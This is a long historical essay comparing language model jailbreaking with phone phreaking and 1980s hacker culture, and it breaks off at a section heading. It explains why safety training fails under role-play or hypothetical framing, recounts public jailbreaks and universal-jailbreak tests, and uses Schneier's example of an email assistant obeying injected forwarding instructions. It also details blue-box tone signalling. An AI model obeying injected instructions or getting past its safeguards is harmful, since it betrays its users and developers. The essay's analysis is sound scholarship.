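# Hacker subculture and the social origins of language model jailbreaking

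## What jailbreaking is and what it might owe to earlier hackers

Jailbreaking a language model means finding an input or series of inputs that gets the model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. The practice became popular after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and much of it happens in public, among hobbyists who post their results under pseudonyms. Observers have compared these hobbyists with the phone phreaks, who explored and manipulated the telephone network, often to make free calls, and with later hackers who stripped the copy protection from software or opened up locked phones.

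Jailbreaks can appear within hours of a model's release. On 13 May 2024, at about 10:30 am Pacific time, OpenAI announced GPT-4o. The announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), described safety measures such as filtering the training data, and reported that more than 70 outside experts had probed the model for risks. At 2:29 pm, according to VentureBeat, a user calling themselves Pliny the Prompter (also Pliny the Liberator) posted a block of text on the social network X. Anyone who pasted it into ChatGPT could get it to write explicit song lyrics or attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray, requests it would otherwise have declined.

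### Why models refuse, and why plain words can get past a refusal

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, including some about explosives, poisons and fraud. The developer then trains the model further to answer questions as an assistant would and to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, says the models must never facilitate acts of violence and other severe harms. A companion essay, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which a user can. For example, the model should generally insult a user who asks for it in fun, but it should refuse to help make a bomb, whatever other instructions come with the request.

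A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a single model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The other form, Claude Mythos 5.1, has a different level of safeguards on the same underlying model. A jailbreak of Fable 5.1 would therefore bypass its safeguards without giving the model any new abilities.

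Trained refusal is only one of the obstacles to jailbreaking. In a 2026 post about an earlier version, Fable 5, Anthropic lists safety training alongside access controls, monitoring and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check a model's inputs or outputs and block whatever they flag as dangerous. A classifier may still block a prompt that gets past the model's own training.

People can attempt a jailbreak in ordinary language because they can phrase the same request in endlessly many ways, and a developer can train a model on only some of them. OpenAI concedes that training "can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors". *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, meaning that the model's response changes when it should stay the same. The model refuses a harmful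 request but complies when the user puts the same request in a role-play or a hypothetical scenario.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) summarises two explanations from Wei and colleagues for why jailbreaking works. Developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and a request can bring these aims into conflict. Safety training may also fail to carry over to situations unlike those it covered. The same paper reports experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who examined the internal activity of openly available models and found that the models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Some attacks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, so a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

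None of this requires the user to write code, which sets language models apart from most earlier targets. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the first weeks of ChatGPT. They point out that getting around a manufacturer's controls on a mobile phone took specialised knowledge, whereas anyone who can read and write can try to jailbreak a chatbot and tell whether it worked. They also cite a user study by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants, in which people with no special training jailbroke models, though participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

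How often jailbreak attempts succeed has changed over time. In December 2022 the programmer Simon Willison found jailbreaking "pretty easy the moment you apply human imagination to the problem". Developers have since added layers of defence. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recounts a test of Anthropic's defences in which more than 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many different forbidden requests, though the attackers did find narrow ones that work on only a few. The result dates from January 2026. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

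That same month, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) still called models with safety training "strikingly brittle". Some of the methods it lists, such as retraining the model on a handful of examples, are not available to someone typing into a chat window, so the description only partly applies to hobbyists.

### Play, status and announcement

The comparison with earlier hackers rests mainly on three norms, or shared expectations about how to behave.

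Play means breaking something because it is interesting to break. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models in their own time, mainly for the sake of it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one answered. Another wanted a fight between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and the comic-book character Drax, got a story in which the two discussed their feelings and hugged, and liked that better. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), a student said that getting an answer the model would normally refuse to give felt like unlocking the next level. *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics* (2026) reads jailbreaks as a creative practice. People who play can also have serious motives. One interviewee wanted to show the public that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have his systems under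 control.

A second norm is that people gain status from what they have managed to break, whatever their job or education. Many finders use a handle, a lasting pseudonym under which they can build a reputation. The security researcher Charlie Miller (2007), in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, recalled that hackers had long traded or sold exploits (working methods of using a flaw) among themselves "mostly for prestige". Many of the interviewees in the language model study also mentioned social credit, and one recalled a ChatGPT post that some 100,000 people saw. They were careful about who deserved the credit, perhaps because recognition is most of what anyone earns. One participant, whose blog post had collected many early jailbreaks, stressed that most of the examples were other people's.

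Finders also announce their exploits publicly, posting the technique or proof that it worked. Inie and colleagues describe public exposés appearing within hours of each big company's release of a new model, mostly on Twitter and Reddit. Developers read them too, because they needed the same information to close the gaps. Finders gain status only from exploits that others hear about, but people also publish to warn others or make them laugh. Only one interviewee recalled being criticised for publishing, and only once.

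The way the researchers chose their interviewees limits these findings. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each for further names, and they defined jailbreaking as open and free of malice. Somebody who quietly jailbroke a chatbot to write scam emails would not have been in the sample. The interviews are good evidence that the norms existed among public jailbreakers by January 2023, but they can't show what share of all jailbreakers followed them. Histories of older kinds of hacking have a similar bias, since people who boasted left more traces than people who kept quiet.

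### What a finder can do with a flaw

A finder, meaning anyone who discovers a flaw in a system they do not own, can keep the flaw to themselves, publish it, report it to the owner or sell it.

People who find a flaw may keep it secret out of selfishness or caution. Some tell nobody in the hope that no malicious person will find the same flaw. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, notes in its guide *Disclosure Choices* that data on the results of this approach are hard to find because the flaws stay hidden.

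Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw without waiting for a fix. According to CERT/CC, its defenders believe that customers should know the full extent of a problem so that they can protect themselves and demand action from the company, and that other researchers need the details to confirm the finding. However, publication also gives the details to attackers. A finder can reduce this risk by announcing that the flaw exists but withholding the technical details while the owner works on a fix.

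In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it to the vendor first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. Miller writes that the usual reward was an acknowledgement when the fix came out. Some companies have also set up bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws under set rules. For Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, for researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks.

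Miller distinguished selling on a black market, where the seller risked prosecution, from selling to legal buyers such as government agencies and security firms. A sale depends on secrecy, because a flaw can become almost worthless as soon as someone announces it, and even a vague description may tell a prospective buyer enough to find it unaided. Miller's partial remedy was for the finder to post a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the description of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the description, but the finder can later use it to prove that they already had the information when they posted it.

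A jailbreak that consists of a paragraph of text is even harder to keep secret, because anyone who sees the paragraph has the jailbreak. The finder can post a screenshot of the model's answer without the prompt, getting some of the credit while revealing less of the method. How much the finder discloses also affects how dangerous the flaw is to everyone else. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks accounts for this by giving a technique the full discoverability score if it is already circulating publicly and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

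### Three meanings of "shaped"

Jenna Burrell, director of research at the technology research nonprofit Data & Society, drew an early link between jailbreakers and older hackers. In Metz's article, a Bloomberg story that *Fortune* carried on 8 April 2023, she places jailbreakers in a long Silicon Valley tradition of breaking new tools, which goes back at least to the 1950s and the early days of phone phreaking. The reference to phreaking is in Metz's paraphrase. When quoted directly, Burrell makes the more modest claim that "a lot of what I see right now is playful hacker behavior", and she cautions that people could use the same methods less playfully.

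A claim that hacker culture "shaped" jailbreaking could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. More than one could be true, since jailbreakers might have taken a word from earlier hackers but come to the behaviour on their own.

On one reading, people and institutions carried hacker culture into jailbreaking, either because the same individuals moved from telephones or software to language models, or because conferences, magazines and companies brought newcomers into contact with veterans. Biographies and organisational records could support this, for example by showing that a jailbreaker used to crack software or that a hacker conference hosted a jailbreaking contest. Some contact certainly existed. The people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed included a penetration tester, whose job is to break into clients' systems with their permission. Anthropic's use of HackerOne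 also involves an older institution, but on the developer's side. It helps explain how companies learned to respond to jailbreakers, but it is little evidence of where the jailbreakers got their habits.

One group can borrow from another without personal contact, because people pick up words and customs from news stories, films and old forum posts. "Jailbreak" came from iPhone owners who removed Apple's restrictions, and "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses so that they can be fixed, came from military exercises by way of computer security. A case for borrowing needs dates and some sign that the later group knew of the earlier one. Arbitrary customs are better evidence than useful ones. Two groups that swap exploits may each start pooling their results because it is useful. No practical need dictates a particular style of handle or a peculiar way of spelling,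 so a match there is much less likely to be a coincidence.

The words the first jailbreakers used are a reason for some caution about how much they borrowed from earlier hackers. When Inie and colleagues asked participants what they called the activity, six said prompt engineering, three said hacking and only two said jailbreaking. Others called it scrying, alchemy or spellcasting. The numbers are tiny, but many people were plainly attacking models before they had settled on a hacker's name for it, so the name cannot explain why they began.

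Similar circumstances may also have produced similar behaviour independently. A company releases a system that huge numbers of people can use and puts limits on it. Trying to get past the limits takes almost no money or effort, success is visible at once, and every fix creates a new puzzle. Curious people in any decade might respond by playing with the system and showing off the results. This explanation would be more plausible if newcomers with no background in hacking behave as the phreaks did, and if the behaviour fades where attempts become expensive or risky.

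There is some evidence of the first kind. The 28 interviewees included an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm, and the user behind the GPT-4o jailbreak told VentureBeat they had not jailbroken anything before language models. Neither fact rules out influence from earlier hackers. Someone who has never cracked a program may still have spent years reading the forums of people who had, so it matters what jailbreakers had read and whom they had talked to, as well as what they had broken before.

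## Phone phreaking, 1950s to 1980s

Phone phreaks began exploring the American telephone network in the late 1950s and were most active in the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to History of Phone Phreaking, a website by the writer Phil Lapsley. Most of the network belonged to the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T, or "Ma Bell") and its regional Bell companies, a monopoly that lasted until 1984. Exploring the network was legal but making free calls was not, and Lapsley notes that by the 1970s people called anyone who stole telephone service a "phone phreak". The phreaks' stories are mostly about curiosity, while AT&T's are mostly about theft, partly because they describe different people.

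### Tones on the voice line

In the 1940s AT&T began using machines instead of operators to connect long-distance calls. Local exchanges counted the breaks in electric current that a rotary dial made as it turned, but those pulses blurred over long wires. AT&T's engineers used audible tones instead, since any line that could carry speech could carry them. Sending commands to the switching equipment over the same circuit as the conversation is called in-band signalling.

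Long-distance calls passed through switches joined by lines called trunks. While a trunk was idle, the equipment at both ends played a steady tone of 2600 hertz (cycles per second) into it, close to the highest E on a piano. To place a call, a switch found a trunk carrying the tone and claimed it by stopping the tone at its own end. It then sent each digit of the telephone number as a pair of tones from a set of six. The digit 1, for example, was 700 and 900 hertz together. Two other pairs marked the beginning and end of the number. When the caller hung up, the 2600 hertz tone returned and the trunk was free for another call.

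A blue box was a small tone generator with about 13 buttons that let a caller imitate these signals. The caller first dialled a free number, such as an 800 number, then held the box to the mouthpiece and played 2600 hertz. The switch at the far end of the trunk reacted as if the caller had hung up, and disconnected the free number. The caller's own exchange kept the line open because it monitored the current on that line, which had not changed. When the tone stopped, the far switch treated the silence as a new call and waited for digits. The caller keyed in the opening chord, the number they really wanted and the closing chord. The switch then put the call through, but the billing record still showed a call to the free number.

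An inventor told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, in *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (1971), that the tones would work if they were within 30 cycles per second of the right frequency. Joe Engressia, a blind student with perfect pitch, could whistle them. The switching circuits could not distinguish his whistle from the company's own signal, though a human operator could.

### How the secret got out

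AT&T published most of what a phreak needed to know. In Exploding the Phone's *Some Historical Documents*, Lapsley lists a 1949 engineering paper as the earliest public description of the dialling tones he knows of. In 1950 Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, ran a magazine advertisement that showed the digits as notes on a musical staff. In 1954 the *Bell System Technical Journal* described the signal for starting and ending calls, and in November 1960 it printed the frequencies. Phreaks remember the 1960 paper as the one that "gave away the keys to the kingdom". History of Information credits it to Breen and Dahlbom.

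Rosenbaum's inventor, whom he calls Al Gilbertson, found the frequencies in an engineering library in 1968 and had a working box about twelve hours later. Gilbertson can't have created the blue box, although Rosenbaum introduces him as its creator, because the Bell System had already found one in 1961. *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article that two Bell System employees, Gum and Oxford, wrote for the company's managers in about 1978, gives that date for the first one the company found and says the device got its name because that one happened to be blue.

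Gilbertson said that Bell had since withdrawn the journal issue from libraries, but the tones were still available elsewhere. In autumn 1971 Steve Wozniak, who was about to start at Berkeley, and Steve Jobs, who was still at high school, searched for them in the library of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center and found them the same day in an international technical standard. By then phreaks could use the tones without knowing electronics. They shared a list of the home organ keys that produced each chord, or mailed each other cassettes of the tones. One blind phreak had the frequencies read onto a talking book.

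### Who the phreaks were and how they met

Many phreaks learned from other people. In about 1966 a man using the name Mark Bernay travelled up and down the West Coast putting stickers in phone books that invited people to ring certain numbers. The numbers were loop-arounds, pairs of test lines that engineers used to check connections. Two people who each rang one number of a pair could talk for free. A recording explained the trick and told callers to try it with their friends after six o'clock. A teenager in Seattle told a blind friend, who told other children at a winter camp for the blind in Los Angeles. They took it home to towns all over the West, and a year later one of them took it to a summer camp in Vermont.

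Engressia had discovered phreaking on his own. He told Rosenbaum that at eight he was whistling along to a recorded message when the line clicked off, and that he called the switching office to ask why. At the University of South Florida he placed long-distance calls for fellow students by whistling, and in 1968 the resulting scandal made the national news. Groups of phreaks in Los Angeles, Seattle, Cambridge and elsewhere began to call him, some of them unaware that the others existed. Engressia gave them each other's numbers, and within a year the groups had become a national network.

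Five of the dozen leading phreaks on a list that Gilbertson gave Rosenbaum were blind. Several told Rosenbaum that talking on a shared line was much like being in a room together, which mattered to teenagers who were lonely at home or stuck in schools for the blind. Their favourite meeting place was the "2111" conference, an unused test circuit in Vancouver that anyone with the right tones could join at any hour. Phreaks swapped methods there, quarrelled, played organ music in switching tones and chatted with sympathetic telephone operators from as far away as Tokyo. The telephone company replaced the equipment on 1 April 1971, and the conference went dead at about four in the morning with four people still on the line.

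John Draper, an engineer who had served in the Air Force, called himself Captain Crunch after a toy whistle from a cereal box that sounded at 2600 hertz. Later writers often credit Draper with discovering the whistle, but Rosenbaum, writing at the time, credited an unnamed phreak. Draper drove around with a switchboard in the back of a van and told Rosenbaum about sending a call around the world to the telephone beside him. "I'm learning about a system," he said. He also told Rosenbaum that his equipment was the most famous in the country and that Ma Bell knew how good he was.

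Phreaks earned that kind of respect through skill and knowledge, and age mattered little. Engressia was "the old man" at 22, and others called him to report each new trick. A blind sixteen-year-old called Randy could imitate a telephone engineer so well that a switchman in Detroit reopened a closed loop-around at his request. Ed, a nineteen-year-old engineering student, compiled a directory of 800 toll-free numbers and had it typed in Braille as well. Handles such as The Cheshire Cat and Dr. No gave phreaks some protection while letting them keep a reputation. Phreaks also reasoned that they could trust anyone the company was after, so members of the network first called Gilbertson on the day the newspapers reported his arrest.

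Play and status therefore mattered as much to phreaks as to the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed half a century later, though public announcement mattered less. Phreaks shared discoveries freely, but mainly with one another, and speaking openly to a stranger risked jail. Many began their conversations with Rosenbaum by insisting that they never did anything illegal.

Some phreaks also wanted money. Gilbertson sold blue boxes at $1,500 each and agreed to make a thousand for a gambling syndicate at $300 apiece, but legal trouble stopped the deal. Others charged families $5 an hour for calls to soldiers in Vietnam. Phreaking for fun was not always harmless either. *The 1970s Version of 4Chan Relied on Telephones for Their Pranks*, an extract from Lapsley's book *Exploding the Phone*, describes how two phreaks intercepted calls to Santa Barbara for half an hour in November 1974 and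 told callers that a nuclear explosion had hit the city. One of the phreaks said they had wanted to see how people would react.

### What publicity changed

Rosenbaum's article appeared in *Esquire* in October 1971. Wozniak read it at his mother's kitchen table and called Jobs, and they left for the library within the hour. Their first attempt, with tones on a cassette, failed because the generator was too imprecise. By early 1972 Wozniak had designed a digital box that worked the first time. The two took handles (Berkeley Blue for Wozniak, Oaf Tobar for Jobs), tracked down Draper and spent an evening trading techniques. They then sold boxes door to door in the Berkeley dormitories for about $170 each. Wozniak guesses that they sold 30 or 40, while Jobs remembered about a hundred.

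They had no earlier link to the phreaks. A magazine article gave them the idea, the custom of using a handle and the name of someone to look for, a clear case of borrowing through the press. Blue boxes were already spreading before the article appeared. Gilbertson told Rosenbaum that "an awful lot of blue boxes are flooding into the country", and there had been arrests in New York and Cleveland.

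The *Youth International Party Line* (YIPL), which also appeared in 1971, was a newsletter with roots in the Yippies, a radical movement against the Vietnam War. Its publisher, a young man using the name Al Bell, printed instructions for cheating the telephone company. Some readers saw free calls as a political act against a monopoly and a war. The newsletter, later renamed *TAP*, was a forerunner of the hacker magazines and bulletin boards of the 1980s.

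Bell also organised conventions at the Hotel Diplomat in New York. Rosenbaum (1973), in *Hackers Before There Were ‘Hackers’*, reports that the first, in 1972, barely filled a basement room and seemed to draw more company agents than phreaks. The second crowded the hotel's ballroom. Bell handed out Lone Ranger masks at the door, an NBC crew filmed, and visitors plugged their cassette recorders into demonstration machines to copy the tones. Workshops covered credit card codes and how to stop an electricity meter. A newcomer could now get in a few hours what Gilbertson had spent years working towards, without knowing anybody or caring how a switch worked.

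### How AT&T responded

AT&T first tried to find out how much fraud there was. In the 1960s it began a secret monitoring programme called Greenstar, which eventually tapped some 33 million calls and recorded 1.5 million of them, according to Lapsley's website Exploding the Phone. Gum and Oxford gave Bell managers a milder account that left out the recordings. They described automatic "toll trunk test units" that scanned for fraud mechanically, with privacy "a prime consideration", and said the early results helped to convict major offenders, many of them linked to organised crime.

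The company also pursued individuals. Police arrested Draper on 8 May 1972, and he told TechRadar that in a single day they also picked up four people from Seattle, three from San Jose and five from Los Angeles. Draper got five years' probation and went to jail in 1977 for phreaking again. Gum and Oxford write that in 1976 police arrested 160 users of such boxes and courts convicted 144. The company publicised the cases as a matter of policy.

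AT&T put its losses from toll fraud in 1977 at about $27 million, but most of that came from fraud unrelated to phreaking, such as giving false credit card numbers or charging calls to strangers. Gum and Oxford attributed only about $1 million a year in provable losses to electronic devices, though they thought the real total might be many times greater.

Publishers could also get into trouble. In 1972 the San Francisco magazine *Ramparts* printed plans for a device that made incoming long-distance calls free. According to Jack Rhysider, host of the hacking podcast *Darknet Diaries*, police used a California law against selling such plans to make the magazine recall the issue, which cost it $50,000. *Ramparts* lasted until 1975, though Rhysider blames the incident for its closure. *Esquire*, which had printed some of the frequencies but no circuit diagram, faced no such action.

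None of this removed the flaw. Gilbertson had predicted that a real fix would take AT&T "a few billion dollars and twenty years", because the company would have to replace equipment across the country. Phone companies eventually fixed it by sending the commands between switches over a separate channel that callers could not reach. A standard for this, Signalling System 7, spread in the 1980s, and blue boxes gradually stopped working in the United States. Some international routes stayed vulnerable longer, and European software pirates were still using the trick in the early 1990s.

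### Phreaks who tried to help

Several phreaks wanted to work with AT&T, and some did so without being asked. Draper told Rosenbaum that phreaks did "a lot of troubleshooting" for the company. Engressia, who dreamed of a job there, called switching offices to report faults, including some toll-free numbers in New Hampshire that callers in Missouri and Kansas could not reach. These reports led to his arrest. A suspicious switchman gave his name to security, which had an agent pose as a trainee on one of Engressia's tours of a switching office and draw him into talking about his blue box. The company then tapped his line, and in 1971 police raided his room in Memphis and took everything, including a toy telephone.

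The judge suspended Engressia's sentence on condition that he never play with phones again. AT&T refused to reconnect him, but a small independent telephone company in Millington, Tennessee, read about the trial and hired him as a repairman.

Engressia had talked to AT&T before, with no better result. *Blind Whistling Phreaks and the FBI's Historical Reliance on Phone Tap Criminality* (CounterPunch, 2008), by the anthropologist David Price, draws on Engressia's FBI file. Bell staff had known about him since the summer of 1968. When one of them interviewed him, he demonstrated his whistle and said he did it for amusement and education, and the employee told the FBI. By August 1969 someone at the company was also monitoring his calls, and FBI director J. Edgar Hoover was writing to the White House about him. A friend of Engressia's then accused the company of illegal wiretapping, and the file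 ends soon afterward. Price thinks AT&T delayed prosecution until 1971 to keep the wiretapping secret, but this is a guess based on the timing.

The Bell managers' magazine published an interview with an unnamed phreak alongside Gum and Oxford's article. He was probably Draper, since his Air Force service and his story of blind friends who wanted a blue box closely match Draper's. He had offered many times to work as a consultant for AT&T, which always refused. He argued that the company could block nearly all blue boxes with equipment it already had, for less than it was spending on security staff. AT&T had some reason to distrust him. He said that billing an innocent third party broke the phreaks' rules, but a Bell security official had testified that he had done it himself, which he denied.

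Other phreaks cooperated by informing on their friends. Nobody had a way to report a flaw on agreed terms, as researchers later could through bug bounties. In Kirkus Reviews' *Curiosity Isn’t Crime*, Lapsley concludes that society should steer curious people towards useful work instead of punishing them. Engressia is a good example of someone who would have welcomed this. Gilbertson, who had a syndicate's order to fill, is a less obvious one, although he told Rosenbaum that he would "just as soon work on either side".

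### Do language models repeat the flaw?

In the blog essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that language models have the same weakness as the old telephone network. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, makes a similar comparison. A language model receives the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which users normally do not see), the user's question and any documents as one stretch of text. Schneier imagines an AI email assistant that opens a message telling it to forward the three most interesting recent emails to an attacker and then delete them. The assistant should treat the message as text to process, but it may obey it as a command. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

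Schneier stresses that patching one attack does not stop the others. AT&T could change its tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but people could still abuse the network as long as callers' voices and the switches' commands shared a line. Developers can likewise block any particular malicious prompt once they know about it, but attackers can write endless others. Schneier notes that AT&T could separate the two channels, but a language model is useful because the text it reads changes what it does, so nobody yet knows how to separate the instructions from the data. Schneier expects that someone may find a way.

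The comparison fits prompt injection better than jailbreaking. Telephone customers had no legitimate need to send switching tones, so AT&T could shut them out of the control channel without honest callers noticing. Chatbot users, however, need to give the model instructions. Even if a developer could perfectly separate the system prompt from the user's words, the model would still have to refuse some of the user's requests, and jailbreakers try to change which ones it refuses.

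A blue box worked on the same principle for some twenty years because stopping it required new hardware across a continent. Developers can retrain a language model or add a classifier far more quickly, so a jailbreak may stop working within days, but they have no equivalent of Signalling System 7 in prospect.

Defenders who cannot prevent an attack can try to limit the damage after it gets in. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as the first step of a longer attack that defenders can interrupt at later stages. AT&T took a similar approach while it waited for its new switches. Its equipment could not tell a blue box's tones from real signals, but its accounting computers could flag unusually long calls, such as a two-hour call to directory enquiries in Akron, Ohio.

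## The computer underground, from MIT to Phrack

"Hacker" was a compliment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) before it came to mean a criminal. Around 1960, members of the Tech Model Railroad Club, a student society, used "hack" for a playful or clever solution to a technical problem, and they kept using the word when they moved from model trains to the university's computers. By the late 1980s, newspapers used "hacker" for teenagers who broke into other people's computers. These teenagers admired skill as much as the MIT students had, but unlike the students, they didn't have permission to use the machines.

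### The MIT hackers and Levy's ethic

Most universities in 1960 let only trained operators touch a computer, but MIT's engineers let students operate one called the TX-0, often at night when nobody had booked it. The students wrote programs for fun, left the tapes in a drawer for others to improve, and in 1962 produced *Spacewar!*, one of the first video games.

The journalist Steven Levy described this circle in *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984) and summed up its outlook as a "hacker ethic" with six principles:

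- Everyone should have complete, hands-on access to computers and to anything else that teaches how the world works.
- All information should be free.
- People should mistrust authority and promote decentralisation.
- Hackers should judge one another by their hacking and ignore degrees, age, race and position.
- People can create art and beauty on a computer.
- Computers can improve people's lives.

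Nobody at MIT had written these rules down. Levy worked them out about 25 years later, largely from interviews with people recalling their youth. His list is therefore better evidence of what readers after 1984 thought hackers believed than of what students believed in 1960. Readers could also adopt the ethic from his book without meeting a hacker.

Free information was also an easy principle to hold at MIT, where the university owned the machines and let students share what they wrote. But someone who applied it to a telephone company's computer was trespassing. MIT students sometimes overstepped too. In November 1963 the student newspaper reported that "telephone hackers" had tied up all the lines between MIT and Harvard.

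### Getting onto the boards

In the 1980s, people without access to a university computer could buy a home computer and a modem and dial into a bulletin board. A board was usually one person's computer in a spare bedroom, connected to a telephone line. Callers read each other's messages, posted their own and copied files.

Meyer (1989), in *The Social Organization of the Computer Underground*, studied the illicit boards for a master's thesis in sociology, mainly by saving messages from several hundred of them over 17 months. The underground had three groups: hackers, phreaks and software pirates. Meyer estimated that there were about 2,000 pirate boards but found no more than a hundred for hackers and phreaks, and experienced users thought fewer than ten of those were worth calling. A security consultant had told a radio audience that there were thousands. The 1983 film *WarGames*, in which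 a teenage hacker nearly starts a nuclear war, had inspired a rush of new boards, but one veteran told Meyer that nearly all were "lame".

A newcomer had to prove that they belonged. Callers had to enter a name and telephone number on the opening screen, and experienced ones gave a handle and a false number. A real name made the operator suspicious. The operator might then ask for references from other members or set a quiz. One questionnaire included questions about how many bits there were in a nibble (four) and what phreaks used a loop for, and ended with "We believe Phones and Computers Belong Together, what do you BELIEVE?" The operator of a pirate board turned away a caller who wanted a free, legal version of the old game *Asteroids*, because the request showed that he didn't know what kind of board he had called.

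Many people learned the customs on easier "anarchist" boards, which mixed pirated games and hacking files with chat about punk rock and skipping school. One hacker told Meyer that he had worked out how to steal long-distance calling codes at his job, without knowing any other phreaks. Somebody later gave him the number of an anarchist board, and a person he met there invited him to a better one. So the same person can start phreaking independently and later learn the culture from others.

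### Handles, groups and Phrack

Once on a board, callers gained status by contributing. Pirates uploaded new programs, and hackers traded system numbers, passwords and instructions. Operators hid some areas from everyone except trusted members. A handle carried its owner's reputation from board to board, and Meyer found that most people kept the same handle for years.

The best-known group, the Legion of Doom, took its name from a team of comic-book villains. Nine hackers founded it in 1984, according to a history in *Phrack* that Rhysider quotes. Members searched telephone companies' rubbish for manuals, typed up what they found and published it in a technical journal. Hackers needed the manuals because they often did not know what to type once they reached a telephone company's computer. The group's bulletin board had a section called The Fifth Amendment, whose documents members could read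 but not copy.

Groups varied in status. Beginners formed clubs to pool stolen calling codes and signed their handouts with the club's name. Elite hackers despised them as self-promoters. A member of one selective group told Meyer that it had taken six years to get in and that every member was the best in the country at something.

*Phrack*, whose name combined "phreak" and "hack", gave these people a shared publication. Craig Neidorf, who used the handle Knight Lightning, started it with a childhood friend when he was 16. The first issue appeared in November 1985 as a text file that readers copied between bulletin boards. It had a list of international dialling codes and articles on picking locks and making small explosives. Later issues carried technical tutorials and "Phrack World News", a column of gossip and news of arrests. Denning, Parker and colleagues (1991) disagreed in the computing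 journal *Communications of the ACM* over how far the magazine encouraged crime.

### Boasting and secrecy

A hacker needed a lasting handle to become known, but anyone who kept the same one for years was easy to follow. Meyer observed that the handle became as attached to its owner as a real name. The quizzes kept out stray callers but did little to stop investigators. Telephone company staff regularly got onto the boards, and from 1985 police ran boards of their own. A sergeant in Austin, Texas, operated one called the Underground Tunnel under the handle Pluto.

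Boasting could bring trouble to other people too. A teenager in Indiana known as Fry Guy stole about $6,000 through a credit card scheme and bragged about it on the boards, where others told him he was breaking the hackers' code. After police caught him in July 1989, he offered to testify against the Legion of Doom, a group he had never belonged to. By then the group was so famous, partly because of *Phrack*, that police routinely asked hackers they arrested whether they were members.

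Hackers also kept quiet because publicity could ruin a discovery. Meyer noted that poorly protected systems were limited in number, and that if a hacker shared one widely, the extra traffic would alert its owner. Hackers therefore taught general methods openly but kept particular telephone numbers and passwords to themselves or a few friends. When one hacker announced a tutorial on breaking into a new telephone company computer, others told him to abandon it. One warned that a careless reader could do great damage and that the companies would tighten security until "no one will be able to learn about their systems".

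The early jailbreakers felt much less of this pressure, and only one of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed recalled any criticism for publishing. The difference makes sense because hackers had more to lose. Someone who published a way into a system could go to prison or lose access that had taken months to find, while a jailbreaker in January 2023 risked little more than an account and could start looking for another prompt the same evening.

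In a guide to subcultures that cites the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman, Grinnell College traces hackers' secrecy to how outsiders treat them. On this view, people in power label hackers deviant, which drives them into anonymity, and the anonymity makes them look guilty. Fear of the police explains much of the screening on the boards, but hackers would have had a reason to hide an open system from its owner even if nobody had called them criminals.

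A few hackers began cooperating with the telephone companies. Michigan Bell caught a Legion of Doom member called Ctrl C in 1987, found him likeable and penniless, and hired him. The company hung posters of him in its offices to remind employees to shred their rubbish, and he signed them. Rhysider recounts that Ctrl C and other members later helped telephone security staff trap a hacker who was crashing their computers. Ctrl C's arrangement with Michigan Bell depended on the company's goodwill and came years before L0pht, a Boston hacker group, moved into paid security work.

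### "The Conscience of a Hacker"

In 1986 Loyd Blankenship, a Legion of Doom member known as The Mentor, wrote a short essay a few days after his arrest for hacking. *Phrack* published it as "The Conscience of a Hacker", and it is also known as the Hacker Manifesto. The narrator is a clever teenager, bored at school, who discovers a computer and feels he has found where he belongs. People there judge him by what he says and thinks, not by how he looks. He complains that telephone service would be "dirt cheap if it wasn't run by profiteering gluttons", and he confesses: "My crime is that of curiosity."

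Curiosity is only one of the narrator's motives in the essay. He is also lonely, angry with the adults who run his school and his country, and proud, since the last crime he admits to is outsmarting people who will never forgive him for it. His wish for people to judge him by his mind closely resembles Levy's fourth principle, although Blankenship could have arrived at it without reading Levy. Blankenship had also just been arrested, which gave him good reason to describe his motives as innocent.

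Blankenship also wrote a beginner's guide to hacking, which *Phrack* published in December 1988. He promised readers that there was "no thrill quite the same as getting into your first system". He told them not to damage any system intentionally, but also to alter whatever files they needed to avoid detection and get back in later. Denning, a computer scientist, pointed out that most system managers count any such change as damage, because they have to undo it before the system is safe again.

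The essay reached far more people than the boards did. In the 1995 film *Hackers*, a government agent reads part of it aloud, and his partner thinks it's cool. A jailbreaker who quotes it today may have first heard it in the film.

### Was it really curiosity?

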